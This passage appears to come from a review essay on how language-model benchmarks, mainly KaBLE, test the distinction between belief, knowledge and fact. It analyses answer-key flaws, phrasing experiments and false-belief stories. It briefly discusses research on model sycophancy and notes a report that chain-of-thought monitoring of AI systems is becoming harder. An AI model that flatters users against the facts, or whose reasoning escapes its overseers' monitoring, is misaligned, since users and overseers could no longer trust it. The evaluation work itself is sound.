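| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | Yes or undeterminable | Yes or undeterminable |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that p. Mary does not believe that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
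| Mary believes that p. James does not believe that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | Not scored |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does Mary know that p? | Yes | Not scored |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does James know that p? | Yes or undeterminable | Not scored |

The leaderboard that Suzgun and colleagues set up for the 24-model study lists the same rules.

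Leaving some false claims unscored is reasonable. Suppose someone says "I know that QR codes were invented in the UK" and asks whether it is true. A reader who understands the word "know" could answer "yes" by taking the text as given, as in an NLI test, or "no" by consulting the facts.

The template in the last row tests what Suzgun and colleagues call awareness of recursive knowledge. If James knows that Mary knows that p, then p is true, but James knows that p only if he has drawn that conclusion. That may be why "undeterminable" is also acceptable. Two of the three answers therefore earn full marks. The preprint's text and results table are also inconsistent about how well models did on this task, so its scores are a poor basis for conclusions about nested knowledge. The journal version found large differences between models on the recursive templates, with Google's Gemini 2 Flash among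 the best.

### What "always yes" scores

Pairing each of the 13 templates with true and false claims gives 26 combinations, of which KaBLE scores 21. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get full marks in 19 of them: all 13 with true claims and six of the eight with false ones. With 500 questions in each combination, it would get 9,500 of the 10,500 scored questions right, or 90%. It would lose marks only on false claims when the question is "Is it true that p?", either alone or after "I believe that p".

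Other simple rules do well too. The table assumes that a rule which consults the facts always has them right.

| Rule | True claims (of 13) | False claims (of 8) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| Report whether p is true, whatever the question is | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Always answer "undeterminable" | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Report whether p is true if the question begins "Is it true"; otherwise answer "yes" | 13 | 8 | 21 |

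The rule with the perfect score uses only the question, not the statement before it, so its answer would be the same whether James believed the claim, knew it or had never heard of it. A partial-input baseline given only the questions could therefore score 100% on KaBLE.

One extra template would expose this rule. KaBLE has two templates in which James and Mary disagree, but both ask about the person who holds the belief. A new template could ask about the other person. After "James believes that p. Mary does not believe that p", the question "Does Mary believe that p?" has the answer "no". After "James believes that p" alone, the same question has the answer "undeterminable". To answer such items correctly, a model would have to work out who believes what.

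KaBLE also doesn't penalize a model for answering "yes" whenever a question contains "know". Four templates contain the word, and KaBLE scores them only when the claim is true, so "yes" is always an accepted answer.

Psychological tests adapted for models have had the same flaw. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) used stories about a faux pas, in which someone makes a tactless remark without knowing the circumstances. LLaMA2-70B correctly judged whether the speaker knew in every story, but the correct answer was always "no". A model that tended to attribute ignorance would have done equally well. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version and did know in another, and the third was neutral.

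Models could plausibly be saying "yes" out of habit. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) found that models asked for judgements about language were biased towards "yes", gave unstable answers, and did little better than chance on some of the tasks. Later models may have less of this bias, but a test in which "yes" is nearly always right can't show whether they do.

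### The gain from "I know that"

Four figures in the preprint by Suzgun and colleagues help to judge whether models rely on the word "know". Each is an average over the 15 models, for true claims only.

| Words before "Is it true that p?" | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.7 |
| p. | 91.2 |
| I know that p. | 92.1 |
| I believe that p. | 83.7 |

Accuracy was 6.4 points higher after "I know that p" than with the bare question, but asserting p without "I know that" accounted for 5.5 of those points. Adding "I know that" to the plain assertion raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, or about 68 more correct answers out of 7,500, which is weak evidence for a special rule about "know". Replacing the plain assertion with "I believe that p" made a larger difference, lowering accuracy by 7.5 points.

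A competent reader with gaps in her knowledge might well produce the same pattern. One of the seed sentences is about the word order of Tobati, a language few people have heard of. A reader asked about it with no context would have to say that she can't tell, which KaBLE marks as wrong if the claim is true. If the questioner has just asserted the claim, the reader has some reason to answer "yes". She has less reason if the questioner began with "I believe that", since a speaker who was sure could have left those words out.

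A greater readiness to say "yes" would also produce the pattern. To separate the two, researchers need to know how often a model says "yes" to false claims as well. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two figures. If H is the share of true claims that a model accepts and F is the share of false claims that it accepts, its ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

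where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0.

Suppose a model accepts 85.7% of true claims and 20% of false ones when it gets the bare question, which gives a d′ of 1.91. If adding "I know that" raised these shares to 92.1% and 40%, accuracy on true claims would rise by 6.4 points, as in the preprint, but d′ would fall to 1.67 because the model would be worse at telling true claims from false ones. Both shares for false claims are invented. KaBLE's scores can't provide a real figure in place of the 40%, because they leave out false claims after "I know that".

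Suzgun and colleagues also conclude that models lack a robust understanding that knowledge requires truth. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that models faced with a false "I know that p" rarely pointed out the contradiction. They tried to verify the claim, or rejected it without mentioning the misuse of "know". But these questions have no gold answer, so the conclusion can't rest on their scores. A model that replies that p is false also implies that the speaker doesn't know it, and people often correct each other this way without commenting on the verb.

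KaBLE does score false claims when it asks only whether a claim is true, and on these questions older models tend to answer "yes". According to Dolan, GPT-3.5, introduced by OpenAI in 2022, recognised nearly 90% of the true claims but fewer than half of the false ones. Since "no" and "undeterminable" both count as correct for a false claim, it must have answered "yes" to most of them.

The journal version divides the 24 models at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released before GPT-4o got an average of 84.8% of true claims and 71.5% of false ones right. GPT-4o and later models averaged 91.1% and 91.5%, so as a group they show no sign of the habit on this task.

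Some newer models do better on false claims than on true ones. OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024 that reasons before it answers, got 98.2% of the false claims right and 94.4% of the true ones. Dolan suggests that developers may have overcorrected when they trained models to make up fewer facts. The answer key could explain the difference on its own, because a cautious model that answers "undeterminable" when it is unsure gets credit if the claim is false but not if it is true.

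### False beliefs held by "I", James and Mary

The correct answer to the belief confirmation questions is always "yes", so success on them proves little. Failure is more informative, because something must be leading the model to another answer when repeating one word would have been enough.

According to Dolan, GPT-4o confirmed the user's stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, fell from over 90% to 14.4%, or 72 correct answers out of 500. Random guessing would have produced about 167, so R1 was systematically choosing a wrong answer when the belief was false.

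This comparison is the best part of KaBLE's design. The statement and the question have the same form in both conditions, and the right answer is always "yes". Only the seed sentence changes, and whether it is true is irrelevant to whether the user believes it. Apart from oddities like "Malatzia", a difference between the two scores has to come from whether the model treats the claim as true.

The effect is much weaker when the believer is someone else. Nature Asia reports how much less often models acknowledged a false belief than a true one:

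| Models | "I believe" (%) | "James believes" or "Mary believes" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o | 38.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3 | 1.6 |

The newer models correctly confirmed that James and Mary held their false beliefs 95% of the time, but did the same for the user only 62.6% of the time. For the older models in the preprint, the figures were 80.7% and 54.4%.

In the newer models, the problem had almost disappeared for questions about James and Mary but had barely shrunk for questions about the user. If the cause were a poor grasp of belief reports in general, we would expect both gaps to shrink together. The verb "believe" appears in both kinds of question, so it can't be the obstacle either. Part of the explanation must be that the user is asking about her own beliefs.

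The 95% for James and Mary is not strong evidence of competence, though, since always answering "yes" would score 100%. The newer models don't say "yes" to everything, because they reject most false claims when asked whether the claims are true. But they could still have a narrower habit of saying "yes" to any question that begins "Does James believe", and KaBLE has no item that would distinguish this habit from competence.

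Scores also vary a great deal between models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, recognised 94.2% of false first-person beliefs, although reports of the journal article often say that all 24 models systematically failed to recognise them. Its accuracy fell to 63.6% when the question was "Do I really believe that p?" Dolan takes this fall as a sign that models may rely on superficial patterns. The leaderboard counts both "yes" and "undeterminable" as correct answers to that question, so more than a third of the model's answers must have been "no", which is not just caution about what "really" meant. But in everyday English, "Do I really believe that?" is often a prompt to reconsider the belief, and a model that read the question that way would first consider whether the claim is true.

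A human baseline for these questions would help, but the preprint has none, and none of the published accounts of the journal version gives one. Most people would presumably say "yes" to "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", but nobody has measured how many would hesitate, or how much adding "really" would change their answers.

Published KaBLE results for 2026 models are also scarce. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, ran the first-person confirmation task on ten open-weight models, including four sizes of Qwen 3.5, a 2026 release, but did not test the leading closed models. The table shows how often each model confirmed the user's belief.

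| Model | True belief (%) | False belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 |

The 93% for Llama 3.3 70B is close to the journal's 94.2%, so the result seems repeatable. Larger models did better within the Llama and Gemma families. The same was true of the Qwen family except for 35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time and scored much like the two smallest Qwen models. Newer models did not generally do better, since the three largest gaps all belong to the newest family.

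In KaBLE, "yes" is always option (A), so a model could also score well by preferring the first option. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to second and third place. Accuracy on false beliefs changed by 11 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 19 for Gemma 3 4B, but by no more than 9 for any other model. Every model still did better on true beliefs than on false ones, so a preference for the first option explains little. The control can't detect a preference for the word "yes", because "yes" was still the right answer in every position.

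### Which question did the models answer?

A model that answered every question by reporting whether p is true would confirm every true belief and reject every false one. It would be applying the colour rule from the eight items about B to real facts. DeepSeek R1's scores look much like those of such a model.

Several outside researchers interpreted the results this way. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School says that models check the fact too early and so avoid recognising the speaker's belief. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia also blames the models' tendency to fact-check by default. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid puts more weight on how much the answers depend on an assertion's phrasing. He notes that models verified claims well both after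 "I know" and in direct statements, which fits the small difference between the two reported in the preprint.

The models failed to acknowledge false beliefs, often because they were correcting them. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reverses this finding when it says that the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief".

Suzgun and colleagues print several of GPT-4o's answers. When a user said she believed that "octothorpe" is another name for the % symbol and asked whether she believed it, GPT-4o explained that the word refers to the # symbol, called her belief incorrect and chose "no". Another user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. This was true, but the news was too recent for GPT-4o, which again chose "no". The model can therefore respond to a true belief as it does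 to a false one if it judges the belief false.

James Zou, the senior author, draws a different conclusion in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. He says that models, even those designed for reasoning, don't yet have a complete or consistent mental model of the person they are talking to. He is concerned about uses such as tutoring, where a program has to identify what a student has misunderstood before it can help.

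The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. A model that kept no record of the user's beliefs might answer from the facts instead, and its answers would then match those of a model that recorded the belief but misread the question. GPT-4o's 98.2% on true beliefs doesn't distinguish the two, because a model that only checked the facts would also get those questions right.

A model might misread the first-person question in particular because people rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. They normally know what they believe, so a listener would look for a more sensible question behind the words, such as whether the belief is right. "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?" is just as trivial, but it looks like a reading exercise, and James isn't there to be corrected. KaBLE's prompt may add to the confusion by asking for "the most accurate option". Nguyen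 and Salim call this misreading "task confusion" and tested for it by changing the wording.

Zou gives an example that is harder to explain as a misreading. If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks "What fraction of our brain do I believe is being used?", the output is a request for clarification and an explanation that the idea is a myth. The answer to his question is plainly the number he has just given. But this is a single example from an interview, and KaBLE has no open questions of this kind.

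Fact-checking also can't explain all of the GPT-4o mistakes printed in the paper. When a user said she believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, the model chose "undeterminable", on the grounds that it couldn't know what she believed unless she had clearly said so. It gave a similar answer about a true belief, that American regulators had approved a new drug for schizophrenia. In both cases, the model treated the question as being about the user's belief but didn't take into account the sentence in which the user had stated it.

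## Experiments that change the wording and keep the claim

Nearly all the beliefs in KaBLE are worded the same way, so its scores can't show whether a model that denied a user's false belief had lost track of the belief or misread the question. Other researchers keep the claim fixed and change the words around it, such as the verb that reports the belief, the speaker's stated confidence or the instructions that come with the question. If the answer changes, the new wording must have caused it. The change is a mistake unless the new wording would also give a competent reader a reason to answer differently.

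### Certainty words in trivia questions

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They took trivia questions such as "What is the capital of France?", started the answer with words like "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and let the model complete it. They tried 50 such openings on four sets of questions, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-3.

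None of the openings contains information about France, so a competent reader would name the same city after all of them. GPT-3 got 47% of the questions right after openings that expressed doubt and 40% after openings that expressed certainty. On capital cities, it scored 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other openings. Factive verbs such as "realize" accounted for most of the difference. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 34.7% after factive verbs and 46.8% after non-factive ones. GPT-4, the stronger model, had a smaller gap, scoring 77.1% and 82.1%.

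Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the kind of text that models learn from. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, expressions like "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Expressions like "maybe it's" were more common in answers, at 436 per million words, than in questions, at 222. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who answer often hedge to be polite. A model that continues "I'm certain it's" may therefore produce the kind of text written by someone who doesn't know the answer. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by changing the training text.

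Numbers had a similar effect. Accuracy usually peaked when the opening gave a confidence of 70% to 90%, and it fell at 100%. Of 100 sampled posts containing "100%", 44 negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three used it to express complete certainty.

In this experiment, changing the wording changed the answers, even though the new wording gave no reason to answer differently. But the experiment tested how a model continues a sentence, which is a different task from interpreting what another person believes.

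### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim adapted 18 expressions from that study and put them into KaBLE's question about the user's own belief, as in "I suppose that p. Do I suppose that p?" The correct answer is always "yes". Averaged over their ten open-weight models, accuracy with "believe" was 28 points higher when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember", 49 for "am certain" and −14 for "seriously doubt", so models confirmed doubts about false claims more often than doubts about true ones.

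The gap for "vaguely remember" is partly a problem with the answer key. "Remember" is usually factive, and Zhou and colleagues list "I vaguely remember" among their factive openings. One of KaBLE's false claims is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade. Urban II called it, so strictly speaking nobody can remember that Urban III did, and a careful reader might answer "no" to "Do I vaguely remember that Urban III called the First Crusade?" This problem doesn't explain the gap for "am certain", because people can be certain of false claims.

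When users said they "seriously doubt" a claim, the models confirmed the doubt 54.4% of the time if the claim was true and 69.1% of the time if it was false. A model that simply reported whether the claim was true would have said "yes" more often for the true claims. The models' answers look more like judgements of whether the user was right to doubt the claim, which require taking account of the verb.

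Nguyen and Salim also varied the user's confidence, as in "I am 40% confident that p". At every confidence level from 0% to 80%, the five largest models confirmed at least 73% of these statements, and usually more than 90%, whether or not p was true. At 100%, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims, depending on the model, and by less than 5 points on true ones. Smaller models had trouble at lower levels too. Across all ten models, average accuracy with "am 80% confident" was 79.0% on true claims and 57.0% on false ones.

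Nguyen and Salim connect this to the earlier finding that "100%" lowers accuracy on trivia questions. However, the way people use "100%" online wouldn't explain why accuracy fell only on false claims. "40% confident" may make it obvious that the question is about the speaker's confidence, while "100% confident" sounds like a plain assertion of p and prompts the model to check whether p is true. Also, if Nguyen and Salim filled in their template literally, it produced ungrammatical questions such as "Do I am certain that p?", and a model would have had to guess what they meant.

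### Telling models not to check the facts

Nguyen and Salim's explanation is task confusion, in which a model answers whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. They first looked for it in the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sorted 9,000 of these chains by their main strategy. Its labels matched the researchers' on 82.5% of a separate sample of 200.

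In 42.9% of the chains of thought, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, these chains of thought led to the right answer only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest, which did about equally well on true and false claims. In one fact-checking chain of thought, about the First Crusade, Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question "asks if the statement within it is true", which is the confusion that Nguyen and Salim describe.

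The same confusion can also lead to a right answer. Llama 3.1 8B also wrote that the question was about whether the statement was true, but it added that the statement was "already given as true" and answered "yes". The judge labelled this as simply noticing that the question repeats the statement. The 42.9% may therefore exclude some cases where a model misread the question.

Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that these figures show only an association, since some prompts might encourage both fact-checking and wrong answers. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what it does. Monitors of AI systems often rely on this reasoning, but the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

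Nguyen and Salim tested for a causal effect by adding to the prompt a sentence that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the percentage of beliefs confirmed, averaged over the ten models. The first two rows combine "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Expression | Claim | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four positive verbs | True | 86.2 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 94.5 |
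| Four positive verbs | False | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | True | 83.2 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 89.1 |
| Vaguely remember | False | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | True | 79.0 | 71.8 | 79.1 | 90.0 |
| Am 80% confident | False | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | True | 54.4 | 43.6 | 62.6 | 78.1 |
| Seriously doubt | False | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy in every row, and requiring it lowered accuracy on false claims for every expression. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs but fail because they perform the wrong task.

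The wording of the instructions complicates this conclusion, because all three describe the question as being about "the user's stated belief". Even the models told to check the facts were therefore reminded what the question was. If misreading the question were the whole problem, they should have checked the claim, set the result aside and answered "yes". Instead, they did worse than with no instruction, which suggests that the result of the check also influenced their answer. But a person told to check the facts before answering might reasonably assume that the facts mattered.

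### Could the instruction simply produce more "yes" answers?

Since the right answer is always "yes", anything that makes a model say "yes" more often will look like better belief tracking. The averages are consistent with this. For the four positive verbs, forbidding fact-checking removed about 63% of the errors on false claims and 60% of those on true claims. An instruction that changed about six in ten of a model's answers other than "yes" into "yes", regardless of the claim, would have almost the same effect. Less fact-checking could also explain both gains, if the models had denied some beliefs in true claims because they wrongly thought the claims were false.

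Nguyen and Salim's controls rule out some alternative explanations. Requiring models to check facts made them say "yes" less often, so extra text at the end of the prompt doesn't by itself increase agreement. The improvement also remained when "yes" moved from option (A) to (B) or (C), so the instruction wasn't just strengthening a preference for the first option.

Moving the options can't rule out a preference for agreeing. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated three preferences that a yes-or-no question mixes together: for an option's position, for the word "yes", and for the affirmative answer whatever its label. He asked ten frontier models about moral dilemmas, switching between "approve" and "oppose", changing the order of the options and sometimes replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference,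 GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for the word "yes" (−0.03) but a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative answer. The main effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, also without reasoning, was a preference of 0.70 for the word "no". Huang used different models and questions, so these figures don't show that Nguyen and Salim's models had either preference, only that reordering the options can leave a large one undetected.

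The most relevant control is KaBLE's question "Is it true that p?", for which "yes" is wrong when p is false. Nguyen and Salim used it only in a separate experiment that reduced the models' attention to the claim. Combining this question with the instruction would be awkward, because a model would be told that its job is not fact-checking and then asked whether a claim is true.

Mismatched questions would avoid this problem. Nguyen and Salim suggest "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" for later work. Forbidding fact-checking should produce more "no" answers to such questions if it helps a model track beliefs, but more "yes" answers if it only encourages agreement.

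The wording needs care because a negative question can sound like a request for agreement. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, raise this concern about questions such as "Is it not probable that…?" In most of their test, they instead pair "Is it true that…?" with "Is it false that…?" For example, if Savir is probably going to be at a party, the right answer to "Is it true that he might be there?" is "yes", and the right answer to "Is it false that he might be there?" is "no".

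Hasan and colleagues then score each model by its competence floor, which is the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, however many "yes" questions the test contains. Only 9 of their 29 models scored above chance. Nguyen and Salim's test has no questions whose answer is "no", so its results can't be used to calculate a competence floor.

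A clearer mismatched question would be "I believe that p. Do I doubt that p?" A full test would also need "I believe that p. Do I think that p?", where the answer is "yes". Otherwise, a model could pass by checking whether the same verb appears twice.

Even without this test, the larger models probably have the ability. Instructing Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B not to fact-check raised its accuracy on false claims with "believe" from 33% to 96%. Without the instruction, the same model answered about 90% of the "Is it true that p?" questions correctly, so it was not simply answering "yes" to everything. This conclusion is harder to extend to every model and expression, especially since accuracy on "vaguely remember" reached only 62.0%.

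### Nineteen ways to say that London is the capital of France

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) describes EoBench, a benchmark that tests how the wording of a false claim affects whether a model accepts it. EoBench expresses each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, which differ in grammatical form, source, certainty or tone. Du and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the facts.

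After reading that the capital of France is London, a model answers two questions, "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" It has accepted the claim only if it answers "no" and then "yes". If it answers "yes" and then "no", it has kept to what it learned in training. Du and colleagues include only facts that the model got right on both questions before it saw the false claim. The score is the context-following rate,

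CFR = C / (C + M),

where C is the number of claims accepted and M is the number of times the model kept to the original fact.

This measure handles yes-saying well, because answering "yes" to both questions counts towards neither C nor M. But leaving out those answers can hide differences between expressions. If a model accepts 30 of 100 false claims, rejects 30 and says "yes" to both questions for the other 40, its rate is 50%, the same as if the three numbers were 5, 5 and 90.

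Ten expressions ranked significantly higher or lower than chance across the 16 models.

| Expression | Example | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London. | High |
| Imperative | Remember that London is the capital of France. | High |
| Formal | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. | High |
| Authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | High |
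| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of France. | High |
| Emotional appeal | Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France! | High |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France. | Low |
| Belief report | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | Low |
| Weak certainty | The capital of France might be London. | Low |
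| Question | Isn't London the capital of France? | Low |

A sensible listener who knows that Paris is the capital wouldn't accept most of these, but she would find some more persuasive than others. She would give more weight to a reference book than to someone's brother, and more to a plain statement than to "might be". The counterfactual doesn't claim that London is the capital, and if anything it implies the opposite. A model that understood "believes" could therefore produce the low score for belief reports, but a model that discounted any claim after that word would produce it too.

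The supposition is a special case because "yes" can be a reasonable answer. If someone says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is, a model that says "yes" may only be following the speaker's request, but EoBench counts the answer as accepting a false claim. "Remember that" might similarly work as an instruction to treat the claim as true. But "remember" is also a factive verb, so the result for imperatives can't show whether the command or the verb made the difference.

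The effects of emotional appeals and child-directed speech are much harder to justify, because the word "sweetie" and an exclamation mark are not evidence about France. But Du and colleagues tested no human participants, so nobody knows how far people would share these tendencies.

Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families accepted fewer false claims. Instruction-tuned models also generally accepted fewer than their base versions, although instruction tuning raised Qwen3-8B's acceptance by 18.1 points.

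A change in wording sometimes changes which answer is right. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models factual questions with a user's suggested answer, framed in 21 ways. The most influential framing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this lowered accuracy by 29 points, compared with 16 for the next strongest framing, in which an expert had suggested X. But the user has just said that "we" think X, so repeating X is a good answer to a question about what we think. The answer key marks it wrong because it lists only the factual answer, and Seo and colleagues treat the larger drop as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

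Their other framings avoid this problem because they include the question "What do you think the answer is?" Models were least swayed when the user was "not very sure" of the suggestion, which is how a sensible listener would respond. But whether the user claimed to be an expert made a difference of at most 2 points, which is surprising if the models were weighing how much the user was likely to know.

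Frontier models respond to evidence about a source's reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed the same wrong answers to different sources and tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the reply made little difference to how often they followed the user's suggestion, so flattery is an unlikely explanation.

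A low acceptance rate isn't always good either. In a further comparison, where half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. It adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a more reliable source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

### Recognising the better source and relying on it

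A model might ignore a source's reliability because it didn't notice which source was more reliable, or because it noticed but didn't use the information. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measures these separately. In the paper's scenarios, two sources give conflicting reports about, for example, where an object is. One source was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The model has to say which source has the better record in one conversation and choose between the two reports in another.

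Zhang and colleagues then exchange the two records and leave everything else the same. If the sources support answers A and B, the effect of the exchange is

Δ = Pr(model chooses B | B's source is better) − Pr(model chooses B | A's source is better).

A model that always follows the better source scores 100, and one whose choices don't depend on the records scores 0. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, because the better source could still be wrong. But if A and B are equally likely beforehand, the sources are independent, and their records reflect their true accuracy, then the better source is right with probability 7/8, and a sensible reader who has to choose should follow it every time.

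The table shows results for eight of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Recognised the better source (%) | Effect of exchanging records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 |
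| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

All eight models could identify the better source almost perfectly, but only some used this information when choosing between the reports. Qwen3.5-27B was more sensitive to the order of the reports and tended to favour the last one. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations, which is a good reason to believe them, but hardly at all to the sources' records.

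The high recognition scores also apply only to a simple comparison. Qwen3.5-27B never recognised when the two sources had equal records. In a separate test, it gave the correct number of successes for both sources only 54.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use information they had already been given. Repeating the relevant facts after the scenario raised the effect of exchanging records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the same facts by source made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effects to 64.4 and 65.0 points. The effect in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout, so an instruction that helps one model may not help another.

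As in Nguyen and Salim's experiment, an added instruction greatly changed the answers, but here a general preference for one answer can't explain the gain, because the better-supported answer changes with the records. A test of attitude verbs could use the same design. One version might say that Ann knows the key is in the drawer and Ben thinks it is on the shelf, and the other would swap "knows" and "thinks". A competent reader should change her answer about where the key is, but not her answers about where Ann and Ben each believe it is.

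## False-belief stories with altered details

In a false-belief task, the reader has to work out what a character believes from what the character has and hasn't seen, whereas a sentence like "Ann knows the key is in the drawer" states the belief directly. Psychologists have given such tasks to children since the 1980s. In one version written for language models, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat from the basket to a box and leaves for work. John comes back without knowing what has happened, so he should think the cat is in the basket. A reader who answers "in the box" has given the cat's actual location instead of John's belief.

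The story doesn't state where John thinks the cat is, so the rule "know means yes" doesn't help. But a model can always answer correctly by naming the place where the object was before someone moved it. The other common type of story has a similar weakness. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so after reading the label she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. A model could get this right by repeating the label.

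### Eight changes to two stories

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 tasks of these two types. The first version of GPT-3 (2020) solved about 40% of them, which is comparable to the performance of children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that such results mean either that the models have a theory of mind or that the tests psychologists use for it don't measure it.

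*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered the popcorn and cat stories, both of which GPT-3.5 had passed, in four ways each. Every change makes the original answer wrong or unsupported. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 still gave to that answer, which was "chocolate" in the popcorn story and the basket (or the glass chest that replaced it) in the cat story.

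| Story | Change | Original answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98 |
| Popcorn | A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97 |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94 |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around | 97 |
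| Cat | Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | 97 |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 |

The question about Mark shows most clearly which shortcut GPT-3.5 may have been using. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should think it is there. GPT-3.5 answered "basket", as would a model that names the original location whoever the question is about. Apart from having both men come back together, the story adds no objects or events that a model might misunderstand. However, the probability of "basket" fell to 54% when the prompt changed from "Mark thinks that the cat is in the" to "Mark will look for the cat in the". GPT-3.5 therefore did not favour the original location equally under both wordings, and the verb "thinks" may have made that answer more likely.

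A better rule would be to name the place where the object was when the person asked about left. This gives the right answer for both John and Mark. It fails when the containers are transparent or Mark phones him, because John then learns about the move after leaving. A researcher who tried only the question about Mark would not detect this rule.

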